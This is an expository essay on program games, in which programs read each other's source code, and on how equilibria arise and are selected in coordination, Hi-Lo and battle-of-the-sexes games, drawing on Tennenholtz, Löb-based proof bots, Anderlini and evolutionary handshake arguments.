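# Coordination and battle-of-the-sexes games between programs that can read each other's source code

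## Coordination games and programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move, and each program receives the other program's source code before it acts. Suppose two programmers have to arrange a meeting this way, without talking to each other or seeing each other's code while they write. Each program names one slot in the week, and the meeting takes place only if both name the same slot. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) includes a problem of this kind, the Scheduling Game, in which the players miscoordinate.

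Economists and computer scientists have studied program games since the 1980s, mainly because readable code makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the field open-source game theory and apply it to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. The work was purely theoretical for a long time, until Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, ran experiments in which language models wrote Python programs that read each other. The programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid. Arranging a meeting is a different problem from both games, because both programmers already want their choices to match.

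### Four games

Meeting problems differ in what the players want besides a match. In a pure coordination game, they do not care which slot they get. In a Hi-Lo game, both prefer the same slot, and in the battle of the sexes, each prefers a different one. The battle of the sexes takes its name from a story R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told in 1957, about a man and a woman who want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to see a prize fight or a ballet.

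In an anti-coordination game, the players do well only if they make different moves. Two teams sharing a room play such a game if both want the morning and neither can use the room when both turn up at once. In Chicken, the best-known related game, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, but it does little harm if both do.

The table gives payoffs for a version of each game with two moves, A and B. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's. In Hi-Lo, A stands for Hi and B for Lo.

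| Game | Both play A | 1 plays A, 2 plays B | 1 plays B, 2 plays A | Both play B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Hi-Lo | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Battle of the sexes | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Anti-coordination | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Each of the four games has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In the battle of the sexes, both players choose A in one and B in the other. The problem of equilibrium selection is to determine which equilibrium the players will reach when a game has several.

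Each game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players randomise. In the battle of the sexes, this equilibrium shows how much the players lose by having no way to agree. Let player 2 choose A with probability q. Player 1 then expects 3q from playing A and 1 − q from playing B. If one of these were larger, player 1 would make that move every time, so player 1 randomises only if 3q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/4. Player 2 therefore plays B, player 2's favourite, with probability 3/4. By the same reasoning, player 1 plays A with probability 3/4.

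Both players choose A with probability 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, and both choose B with the same probability, so they match only 3/8 of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 3 × 3/16 + 1 × 3/16 = 3/4, which is less than the 1 a player would get from matching on the other's favourite. Most mismatches occur because each player chooses their own favourite, which happens with probability 9/16. In the remaining mismatches, which have probability 1/16, each chooses the other's favourite.

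The other games have similar mixed equilibria. In pure coordination, each player picks either option with probability 1/2, so they match half the time and each has an expected payoff of 1/2. In Hi-Lo, each player chooses Hi only a third of the time and has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than each would get if both chose Lo. Both choosing Lo is also an equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing alone. It would be odd for two sensible people to play either of these equilibria when they could both choose Hi, but the definition of equilibrium allows it.

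### Program games and program equilibrium

The ordinary game whose moves the submitted programs choose is the base game. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a recent formal definition of the game built on top of it. Write run(p, q) for the move that program p outputs when it receives the text of program q. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the players' moves in the base game are run(p, q) and run(q, p). Player 1's payoff is then

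U₁(p, q) = u₁(run(p, q), run(q, p)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the base game, and player 2's payoff U₂ has the same form. The program game is the game with these payoffs, in which the strategies are programs.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs (p\*, q\*) such that U₁(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₁(p, q\*) for every program p that player 1 could submit, and U₂(p\*, q\*) ≥ U₂(p\*, q) for every program q that player 2 could submit. The term comes from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The definition requires every program to eventually output a move against every other program, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a small programming language without loops.

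The player in these games is the programmer, who has preferences and chooses a program. Critch and colleagues separate player from program by describing two games, one that the designers play by choosing agents and one that the agents then play by choosing moves. The equilibrium condition applies to the designers, because a program cannot deviate from its own code, even when another move would have given its programmer a higher payoff. A programmer can deviate only by submitting different source code, which the other program will read.

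The programs read each other only after both programmers have chosen them, so a programmer who wants to take advantage of readable code has to guess what sort of program the other will write.

### CliqueBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium of the base game is for both to defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation.

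The following program changes this:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the two texts are identical, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues note that two programs that ignore their input and always defect are also in equilibrium with each other.

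The idea has several origins. R. P. McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988) called the program MIRROR in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and learned of McAfee's result only as his own article was about to go to print. Ariel Rubinstein presented a version in a 1998 book on bounded rationality. Tennenholtz then analyzed the program in terms of equilibrium and showed that the same kind of construction supports a wide range of outcomes in any base game. The name CliqueBot comes from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) and refers to the clique of exact copies that the program cooperates with.

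The pseudocode refers to `my_source`, but a program can't contain a full copy of its own text, because it would have to be longer than itself. Howard solves this by writing the program as a list of instructions followed by the same list in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program starts with the quoted passage and then repeats that passage in quotation marks. Howard printed a working 37-line example in BASIC, in which the second half stores the first half as data.

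He also worked out how the program would do in a tournament where each program plays every other program once. With five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each defector scores 9 and each MIRROR scores 13. Each MIRROR loses nothing against the defectors and gains an extra point in each of its four games against other MIRRORs.

### Comparing, simulating and proving

CliqueBot simply compares the other program's text with its own. This takes little computation and always gives an answer, but very small differences defeat it. Howard pointed out that adding a few spaces to one line creates a new type of program that will not cooperate with the old one. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who has written several papers on the subject, imagines one programmer writing "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another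 writing "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two rules mean the same thing, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. A programmer can loosen the test by accepting a list of texts or, as Howard suggested, by comparing only the subroutine that handles this particular game. Looser tests can be exploited, however. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs checked whether the opponent's code contained certain words, and he thinks the winner included the words and defected anyway.

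A program can run the other program and see what it does instead of comparing their texts, so differences in spacing and variable names don't matter. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks, which is the main reason Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer it. But if both programs simulate each other, program 1 runs program 2, which runs program 1, and so on, and neither ever outputs a move. Howard saw this regress and proposed a time limit for each program to answer. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the regress by having each program, with a small probability, skip the simulation and cooperate.

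A program can also try to prove what the other program will do. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects if it does not. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, because FairBot then cooperates only when the opponent will too. It is much less obvious what two FairBots do against each other, because each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with that rule.

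The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic about formal systems that include ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove the conditional "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for a particular statement, it can also prove the statement itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the conditional for every statement. This is surprising, because the conditional looks like a harmless statement of the system's own reliability.

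Suppose two FairBots play each other, perhaps written by different authors in different programming languages. Let the statement in Löb's theorem be "both programs cooperate". If this statement had a proof, each program could find a proof that the other cooperates, and its own code would then make it cooperate, so the statement would be true. The formal system can prove this implication from the two programs' source code, so the theorem's condition holds. The system therefore proves that both programs cooperate, each program's search succeeds, and both cooperate.

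This argument assumes that the programs can search through proofs of any length. Critch and colleagues study a version called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), which stops searching after a fixed number of characters, and show that two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since rebuilt the result on a fully specified proof system and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

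The limit matters in practice because the programs in Critch and colleagues' paper go through all possible strings in alphabetical order until they find a proof, and even a proof that an always-defecting program will defect takes more than ten characters. Real proof searches would be less wasteful, but Cooper and colleagues doubt that the method could handle something like a large neural network.

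The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues describe a mirror image of DUPOC that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two copies of this program defect when the limit is high enough, although it sounds more generous than DUPOC. This is because two copies of DUPOC cooperate at such limits, and Duclaux and colleagues prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in both programs also swaps the moves they make. In each case, mutual cooperation and mutual defection were both consistent, and the programmers' choice of what to search for decided between them.

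### A different difficulty

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programmers know which outcome to aim for, because mutual cooperation is the only one that both prefer to mutual defection. The obstacle is that each could gain by defecting, and CliqueBot and FairBot remove that gain in different ways. A matching game has no such gain to remove, because a player who breaks a match gets 0. Weisstein draws the same contrast in *Battle of the Sexes*, describing the game as a problem of selecting among equilibria rather than deciding whether to cooperate.

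The two programmers arranging a meeting face the hard part earlier, when they write their programs. To use a version of CliqueBot, each has to decide which slot it will name and exactly how to write it, without knowing what the other has decided. Readable code might help them, since a program can adjust its slot after reading the other's code. Or it might only replace the problem of picking the same slot with the problem of picking compatible programs. Whether it helps could also depend on whether the programmers are indifferent between the slots or each prefers a different one.

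## The case that readable code adds equilibria instead of choosing one

On a pessimistic view, readable code makes the two programmers' choice harder. The program game keeps the base game's equilibria and adds many more, some of them wasteful. The programmers still have to choose among them without seeing each other's code.

### Equilibria that survive

Suppose both players in the battle of the sexes submit a program that ignores its input and always plays A. Player 2 would rather meet at B, but no program player 2 submits can change player 1's move, so player 2 gets 1 by playing A and 0 by playing B. Player 1 already has the best payoff in the game. The two programs are therefore in equilibrium, and so are two programs that always play B.

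Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a pair of moves is an equilibrium of the base game, the two programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium of the program game, however much or little of the other's code each program can see. In Hi-Lo, two programs that always play Lo are still in equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each, although both programmers would prefer Hi. Duclaux and colleagues also show that if both players can always change their program's move without changing what the other program sees, the program game has exactly the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the base game. Any new outcomes therefore depend on programs being able to detect a change.

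Mixed equilibria are less secure. Suppose player 2 picks "always A" with probability 1/4 and "always B" with probability 3/4, then submits the chosen program. Player 1 can submit a program that recognises these two texts and plays the same move. The players then match every time, and player 1 expects 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 3/2, twice the payoff of the mixed equilibrium, so readable code removes a bad equilibrium here.

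*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) discusses the same difficulty for commitment devices, which include programs, contracts and hired lawyers. If a player randomises while choosing a device, the opponent's device can read the result. But in Tennenholtz's model, a program outputs probabilities and the random draw comes afterwards, so reading the program reveals only the probabilities. Two programs that always output the mixed-equilibrium probabilities are therefore in equilibrium, and they still match only 3/8 of the time.

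### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

The new equilibria come from threats. Tennenholtz worked out which payoffs threats can support, in a result that game theorists call a folk theorem because it resembles an older one about repeated games. It uses two conditions. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it with some pair of strategies, where each player may randomise but does so independently of the other. It is individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax value, the most a player can secure when the other tries to hold the payoff down. For player 1 this is

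v₁ = min over σ₂ of max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, σ₂),

where σ₂ is any strategy of player 2, including a random one, and s₁ is any move of player 1. Tennenholtz's theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

To prove it, he wrote a general version of CliqueBot. With two players, it amounts to this:

```
def Agreement(opponent_source, my_number):
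    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return agreed_strategy[my_number]
    else:
        return punishment[my_number]
```

The programmers first choose the pair of strategies they want to support and write it into the program. They also include each player's strategy for holding the other to the minimax value. The program's choice of strategy depends on whether it is acting for player 1 or player 2, so two identical programs can play different strategies.

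Two copies of the program play the agreement. A player who submits a different program gets at most their minimax value, which is no more than the agreement gives them, so the pair is a program equilibrium. No program equilibrium can give a player less than their minimax value, because in a two-player game each player can guarantee that much by submitting a program that ignores its input and chooses its action at random with suitable probabilities.

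In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld sums up the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma as "almost everything can happen". In his example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, the first player gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the second gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. Both payoffs are above the minimax value of 1, so this is an equilibrium too. The theorem rules out one player always cooperating while the other always defects, since the cooperator would get 0.

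### What the theorem adds to matching games

In the battle of the sexes, if player 2 plays A with probability 1/4, as in the mixed equilibrium, player 1's expected payoff is 3/4 from either move. Any other probability would give player 1 more from one of the moves, so player 1's minimax value is 3/4. The game is symmetric, so player 2's minimax value is also 3/4.

The payoffs (3, 1), (1, 3) and the wasteful (3/4, 3/4) are therefore all program equilibria. Other program equilibria have no counterpart in the base game. For example, two copies of Agreement could each flip a fair coin between A and B, for an expected payoff of 1 each. In the base game, player 1 would respond to a coin-flipping opponent by always playing A, for 3/2. In the program game, any such change alters the text and triggers the punishment, so both programs keep flipping. A payoff of 1 is the most that independent randomising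 can give each player when they split equally, although a lottery that both programs share can do better.

In pure coordination, an agreement can be an equilibrium even when a change by one player would benefit both. The minimax value is 1/2, because a player facing a fair coin matches it half the time. Suppose the players agree that player 1 always plays A and player 2 plays A with probability 0.6, so that each gets 0.6. Both would get more if player 2 always played A. But player 2 can make that change only by submitting a different text, and player 1's program responds to a different text by flipping a coin. Player 2 would then get 1/2, so the agreement is an equilibrium. An agreement to guess at random, which gives each player 1/2, is also an equilibrium.

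The table compares the two kinds of equilibrium payoff in each game.

| Game | Equilibrium payoffs in the base game | Minimax value | Program-equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | (1, 1) | 1 | All feasible pairs with at least 1 each, including (2, 2) |
| Pure coordination | (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) | 1/2 | All equal pairs from 1/2 to 1 |
| Hi-Lo | (2, 2), (1, 1), (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | All equal pairs from 2/3 to 2 |
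| Battle of the sexes | (3, 1), (1, 3), (3/4, 3/4) | 3/4 | All feasible pairs with at least 3/4 each |
| Anti-coordination | (3, 1), (1, 3), (3/4, 3/4) | 3/4 | All feasible pairs with at least 3/4 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the base game's only equilibrium is bad, so the additions are welcome. The other four games already have efficient equilibria, and the theorem adds only worse payoffs. In pure coordination, every new payoff is below 1, and in Hi-Lo every new one is below 2. In the battle of the sexes, for any new pair of payoffs, either (3, 1) or (1, 3) is at least as good for both players and better for at least one.

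Each payoff can also be supported by infinitely many program texts, and programs with different texts don't coordinate with each other. Suppose both programmers in a pure coordination game write an Agreement program that plays A, but one of them leaves an extra space. The texts don't match, so each program flips a coin, and the players get 1/2 each. Two programs that always play A would have got them 1 each, because such programs don't check the other's text. In the battle of the sexes, if player 1 writes the program for (3, 1) and player 2 writes the one for (1, 3), both programs punish and each player gets 3/4, less than the 1 that either would have got by writing the other player's program.

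Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their version of the theorem. They imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same contract. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening without communication, but think it fairly likely if the buyer and seller can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. The programmers in a program game have no such conversation unless the rules include one.

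### Promises to match the other player

A programmer can submit the instruction "I will match you" instead of naming a move. If both programmers do this in a pure coordination game, both playing A and both playing B are consistent with their instructions. If one promises to match and the other promises to mismatch, no pair of moves is consistent with both. Kalai and colleagues give these two cases for the Prisoner's Dilemma and add a retail example in which two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

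Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, base a theory on promises like these. A conditional strategy is a rule that gives a player's move for each move the other might make. Their example is two people planning a holiday. If each will go only if the other does, they may both go or both stay at home. If one wants company and the other wants to avoid it, no outcome is consistent with both rules.

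To turn this into a game, Bastianello and Ismail have to decide what players get when their rules don't determine an outcome. In their main model, the players get the worst payoff in the game, unless one of the consistent outcomes is best for both. Two "match you" rules therefore lead to Hi in the Hi-Lo game. In the battle of the sexes, they give both players 0, because the players disagree about which match is better. Bastianello and Ismail also consider giving the players the average of the consistent outcomes, which would be (2, 2) in the battle of the sexes. In either version, a scoring rule that the players did not write settles what their promises left open.

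Their model also has an equilibrium in which the players never meet. If each adopts the rule "I will do the opposite of you" in the battle of the sexes, the only consistent outcomes are the two mismatches, which give both players 0. A player who switches to another rule gains nothing, because the other still avoids every match. Payoffs can fall lower here than in Tennenholtz's theorem because a rule that responds to the other player's actual move can always avoid matching it, while a program that responds only to the probabilities of the other's moves will sometimes match by accident.

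Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, let programs condition their actions on the other player's action and on their own. They find that an encounter can have no coherent outcome, exactly one, or several. A program that cooperates if and only if it defects has no coherent outcome against any program. If each program cooperates if and only if it itself cooperates, all four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma are coherent. Deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. Van der Hoek and colleagues regard multiple outcomes as natural and compare them with the several Nash equilibria of an ordinary game, but multiple outcomes don't give a programmer a definite meeting slot.

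Kalai and colleagues avoid the circularity by having each device respond to the other device rather than to that device's move. For example, a shop can advertise a posted price together with a rule for responding to its competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to undercut the other's posted price by $50, both sell at $450.

The same change makes "I will match you" well defined for the two programmers arranging a meeting. Each program could list a slot and then play the slot that the other program lists. If player 1 lists A and player 2 lists B, player 1's program plays B and player 2's plays A, so they miss each other. They would have met if exactly one program had adapted. The programmers now have to agree on whose program adapts, and in the battle of the sexes each prefers that the other's does.

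Proof-based programs can fail to coordinate in the same way. Suppose one programmer submits a program that plays A if it can prove that the other program plays A, and otherwise plays B. The other programmer might submit the same program with A and B swapped.

Duclaux and colleagues' result about swapped labels implies that these two programs make opposite moves. Swapping the labels in both programs turns each into the other, so if both played A, both would also have to play B. The program that looks for A can't play A, because it does so only after proving that the other plays A too, and their moves differ. It therefore falls back on B, and the program that looks for B falls back on A. Each plays the other programmer's preferred slot, and both get 0.

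### Whether Nash equilibrium is too weak a test

Defenders of readable code can reply that all these bad outcomes pass only a weak test. An agreement to match 60% of the time passes it, even though both programmers could easily do better together. Oesterheld says that papers on program games almost always use this test and usually leave the wish for good equilibria informal. A game theorist at his conference poster found it strange that nobody had built the idea of a robust program into a formal definition of equilibrium.

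A stricter definition of equilibrium might rule out the bad equilibria, or populations might evolve away from them as programs that do well become more common. In Duclaux and colleagues' main simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, every population they sampled ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium.

That result comes from a game in which both players prefer cooperation to the old equilibrium. Hi-Lo is similar, since a process that favours higher payoffs would tend to favour Hi. In pure coordination, removing every wasteful equilibrium still leaves A and B, which are equally good. In the battle of the sexes, it leaves (3, 1) and (1, 3), and each programmer prefers a different one.

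## The case that readable code is enough when interests coincide

If both programmers want the same outcome, neither gains by threatening the other, so the threats behind the bad equilibria look less plausible. On an optimistic view, readable code can then only help, because each program can see what the other will do and coordinate with it. In *Program equilibria and complexity*, a set of notes that uses automated eBay bidding as its example, Vartiainen (2007) conjectured that coordination failures cannot occur between programs that read each other's code. In competitive games, however, Vartiainen expected each side to waste resources on outdoing the other.

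### Programs that pay for complexity

Vartiainen's programs are finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton starts in one state and reads the other automaton's code symbol by symbol. After each symbol, it switches to the state given by its rules, and at the end it plays the move assigned to its final state. Each player gets the payoff from the base game minus a penalty for complexity, which is never smaller for an automaton with more states.

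The model penalises complexity partly because some games have no equilibrium otherwise. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the moves match and the other wins if they differ. For any finite set of automata that one player might submit, the other can submit a larger automaton that recognises and beats every one of them. Without a penalty, the players always have a reason to submit larger automata. If the penalty grows without limit as complexity increases, only finitely many automata are worth submitting, and Vartiainen shows that an equilibrium exists.

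The notes support the conjecture about coordination only with Proposition 6, which they do not prove. According to the proposition, the payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium of a "coordination game" approaches 1 as the cost of complexity shrinks to zero. But this game pays each player 1 if their moves differ and 0 if they match, which raises the separate problem of how identical programs can act differently. In a game that rewards matching, a good symmetric equilibrium is easy to find, since both players can submit a one-state automaton that always plays A.

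Proposition 6 also covers only the best symmetric equilibrium, while the conjecture is about all of them. In Hi-Lo, two programs that always play Lo remain in equilibrium in Vartiainen's model, however large the penalty for complexity, because each needs only one state, the fewest an automaton can have.

### Messages that reveal an intention to play Hi

A stronger argument comes from a model in which programs exchange messages instead of reading each other's code. Anderlini (1999), in *Communication, Computability, and Common Interest Games*, studies games with one pair of payoffs that is better for both players than any other pair. Hi-Lo is such a game, but the battle of the sexes isn't. Pure coordination also qualifies, because a match on either slot gives the same payoffs, (1, 1).

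Each player submits a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. The machine sends one message, which can be any whole number, and chooses its move after seeing the other machine's message. The messages don't affect the payoffs or commit either machine to a particular move.

Talking alone does not remove the bad equilibrium, since two programs can ignore all messages and play Lo. Anderlini therefore uses a stricter test based on Reinhard Selten's idea of a trembling hand. Each player submits the intended program with probability 1 − ε and, with small probability ε, submits one drawn at random from some range of mistakes. A program passes the test if it is a best response to an opponent who makes such mistakes, as ε shrinks to zero. These mistakes sometimes produce unexpected messages, and a player can use Bayes' rule to infer what kind of program probably sent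 them.

This still isn't enough, because the mistakes might make Lo the more likely move after every message. Anderlini also requires the mistakes to be computable. A program must be able to calculate the probability of each mistake and list the programs that might play Lo.

A player can then write a program that reveals that it will play Hi. The program goes through the list of programs that might play Lo, stopping when the remaining ones are very unlikely compared with itself. It runs each program it has listed to find out what message that program sends. Then it sends a number that neither those programs nor the player's equilibrium program sends, and plays Hi whatever the reply.

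Suppose this program has probability 0.001 among the mistakes, and the programs it has not reached have a combined probability below 0.0001. A player who receives its message can infer a probability above 10/11 that the sender will play Hi. In the running example, Hi is the better reply whenever this probability is above 1/3, so the player plays Hi. In games where Hi is riskier, the sender has to rule out more programs first, which takes more computation.

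This is circular, because the program has to refer to its own probability, which depends on the program's text. Anderlini solves this with a fixed-point theorem from the theory of computation, and notes that the same theorem guarantees that self-recognising programs like Howard's MIRROR exist.

Suppose the players are in an equilibrium at Lo, and the worst possible payoff is −1, for a program that never stops running. A player who switches to the revealing program gets 2 from the intended opponent and at least −1 from a mistaken one, so switching gets at least 2(1 − ε) − ε = 2 − 3ε. Staying at Lo gets at most (1 − ε) + 2ε = 1 + ε. Switching is better whenever ε is below 1/4, so Lo cannot be an equilibrium in that case. Anderlini proves that for small enough ε, every equilibrium gives the players the efficient payoffs. *Cooperation and Effective Computability* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1995)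 proves a similar result for games that repeat forever, in which the players use the early rounds as messages.

The theorem requires the possible mistakes to include a whole family of revealing programs, all of which play Hi. Anderlini shows that an allowed distribution of mistakes can come arbitrarily close to any other distribution, but every allowed distribution leaves out infinitely many of the programs that might play Lo. To prove that an equilibrium exists, he uses a special case in which no mistaken program ever plays Lo, and he calls this argument unsatisfactory.

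### The secret handshake

Evolution offers another route from Lo to Hi, and it doesn't require anyone to reason about mistakes. Imagine a large population of programs that meet in random pairs, in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. At first, every program always plays Lo and earns 1. Then a few copies of a new program appear:

```
def Handshake(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
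        return Hi
    else:
        return Lo
```

Handshake earns 1 against the residents and 2 against copies of itself. If its share of the population is ε, its average payoff is (1 − ε) + 2ε = 1 + ε, while the residents still earn 1. Handshake therefore spreads, and its advantage grows with its share.

The argument comes from Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, does better than any small group of invaders. Robson argues that a mutant can destroy any such strategy if another one has a higher payoff. The mutant carries a signal that doesn't reduce its payoff, and looks for the same signal in others. Robson illustrates this with a coordination game. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mutants reach the better outcome only temporarily.

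Biologists know a similar problem as the green-beard effect. A gene might give its carriers a visible label and make them generous to anyone with the label, but a mutant could then carry the label without being generous. Howard points out that this can't happen to programs that recognise their own code, because for them "the 'label' is the gene itself". In Hi-Lo, a program would gain nothing from a fake signal anyway, since it gets 0 if it gets the other program to play Hi and then plays Lo itself.

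### How a bad convention can defend itself

Handshake succeeds because the residents treat it like any other program. If the residents can read code too, they can treat it differently. Suppose the residents all run a version of CliqueBot that plays Lo with its copies and randomises against strangers:

```
def LoClique(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return Lo
    else:
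        return Hi with probability 1/3, Lo with probability 2/3
```

An intruder that reads this code learns only the probabilities. Its expected payoff is 2/3 whether it plays Hi (1/3 × 2) or Lo (2/3 × 1). The residents earn 1 from each other, so the intruder does worse.

The table shows the payoff each program gets when two programs play Hi-Lo, a game that always gives both players the same payoff.

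| | AlwaysLo | Handshake | LoClique |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlwaysLo | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Handshake | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| LoClique | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

If a share ε of the population is Handshake and the rest is LoClique, Handshake earns (1 − ε) × 2/3 + 2ε = 2/3 + 4ε/3 and LoClique earns (1 − ε) + 2ε/3 = 1 − ε/3. Handshake earns less when its share is below 1/5, so a small group dies out, but a group larger than that would take over.

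Herold and Kuzmics (2009) prove a general version of this result in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*. They study how preferences evolve when players can see each other's preferences, which plays the same role as reading code. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) had found that only efficient outcomes can be stable if players care solely about outcomes. Herold and Kuzmics let a player's preferences also depend on the opponent's type, so residents can be spiteful towards every type except their own. Then any outcome in which both players use the same strategy and get more than their minimax value can be stable, if players recognise each other's types reliably enough. The handshake fails because, as they put it, it "is actually not secret".

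In Hi-Lo, this rules out almost nothing. If the residents play Hi with probability h against each other, each expects

2h² + (1 − h)² = 2/3 + 3(h − 1/3)².

This is more than the minimax value of 2/3 for every h except 1/3. Even a population that chooses between Hi and Lo with a fair coin, earning 3/4, can keep out small groups of intruders. The same can happen in pure coordination, where residents that play A 60% of the time against each other earn 0.52 and can limit strangers to 1/2.

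Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that LoClique always recognises its copies, but detects a stranger only with probability p and otherwise plays Lo. Handshake then needs a share of p/(3 + 2p) to spread. This share is 1/5 when p = 1, 1/12 when p = 0.3, and zero only when p = 0, where the handshake is truly secret.

It is harder to see how LoClique would take over a population. A few copies among AlwaysLo programs, which always play Lo, would treat them as strangers and earn about 2/3, while the AlwaysLo programs would earn about 1. In a population of just these two programs, LoClique earns more than AlwaysLo only when it makes up more than half.

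A more tolerant version could also play Lo with AlwaysLo and randomise only against other programs. It would earn as much as AlwaysLo until a third program appeared, so it could become common by chance. Herold and Kuzmics use the same observation to show that no type that treats all opponents alike can be stable in their strongest sense. But the tolerant version gets only 2/3 when it meets Handshake, while AlwaysLo gets 1. Repeated invasions would therefore make the tolerant version rarer, and Handshake might eventually invade successfully. The strict LoClique avoids this problem because it also punishes programs that don't punish.

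### Why the optimistic arguments miss this defence

Robson assumes that residents do not react to the mutant's signal, so the argument leaves out LoClique. That assumption is reasonable for a new signal in nature, but much less so for programs that receive each other's full source code.

In Anderlini's model, a player could try a similar defence by replying to every unfamiliar message with Lo. This fails because unfamiliar messages sometimes arrive, and their sender may be almost certain to play Hi. The player would then do better to reply with Hi, and can drop the threat unnoticed because the opponent sees only a message and not the code behind it.

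When the code is readable, a player who removes the threat from LoClique has submitted a visibly different text, and the other LoClique responds as it would to any program that isn't a copy of itself. Suppose mistakes occur with probability ε. A player who keeps LoClique gets 1 from the intended opponent and at least 2/3 from a mistaken one, for an expected payoff of at least 1 − ε/3. A player who submits anything else gets 2/3 from the intended opponent and at most 2 from a mistaken one, for an expected payoff of at most 2/3 + 4ε/3. As in the invasion, keeping LoClique is therefore better whenever ε is below 1/5, so two copies of LoClique stay in equilibrium under any distribution of rare mistakes.

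Anderlini's result is weak evidence for the optimistic view of readable code because it relies on each player being able to change a program's behaviour without the other seeing. In the model, messages are readable but code is hidden, and making the code readable too brings back the bad equilibrium.

LoClique also needs to randomise. Suppose that the residents always play Lo with each other and can't randomise against strangers. An intruder can carry a copy of the residents' code, run it on its own text to find out which move they will make against it, and make the same move. It gets at least 1 from each resident and 2 from each of its copies, so it spreads. This agrees with Anderlini's remark that the code-reading programs of McAfee and Howard, which don't randomise, would reach the efficient outcome in a common interest game. Vartiainen's automata can't randomise either, although the players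 can randomise over which automaton to submit. In any case, Proposition 6 would be compatible with a defended bad equilibrium, because it concerns only the best equilibrium.

The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues seem to support the optimistic view, since populations playing the Prisoner's Dilemma ended in full cooperation. The simulations use replicator dynamics, a standard model in which a program's share grows when it earns more than the population average. In the main set of eight programs, DUPOC was sometimes the only survivor. More often it shared the population with a program that always cooperates and another that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with the unconditional cooperator. The result was nearly as strong when the researchers added two programs, with 97.5% of the sampled populations reaching full cooperation.

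But the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easier case than Hi-Lo. Two defectors each earn their minimax value, so a population of defectors cannot push an intruder such as MIRROR below what the residents earn. In Hi-Lo, the residents earn 1 at Lo and the minimax value is 2/3, so they can punish an intruder by holding its payoff below 1.

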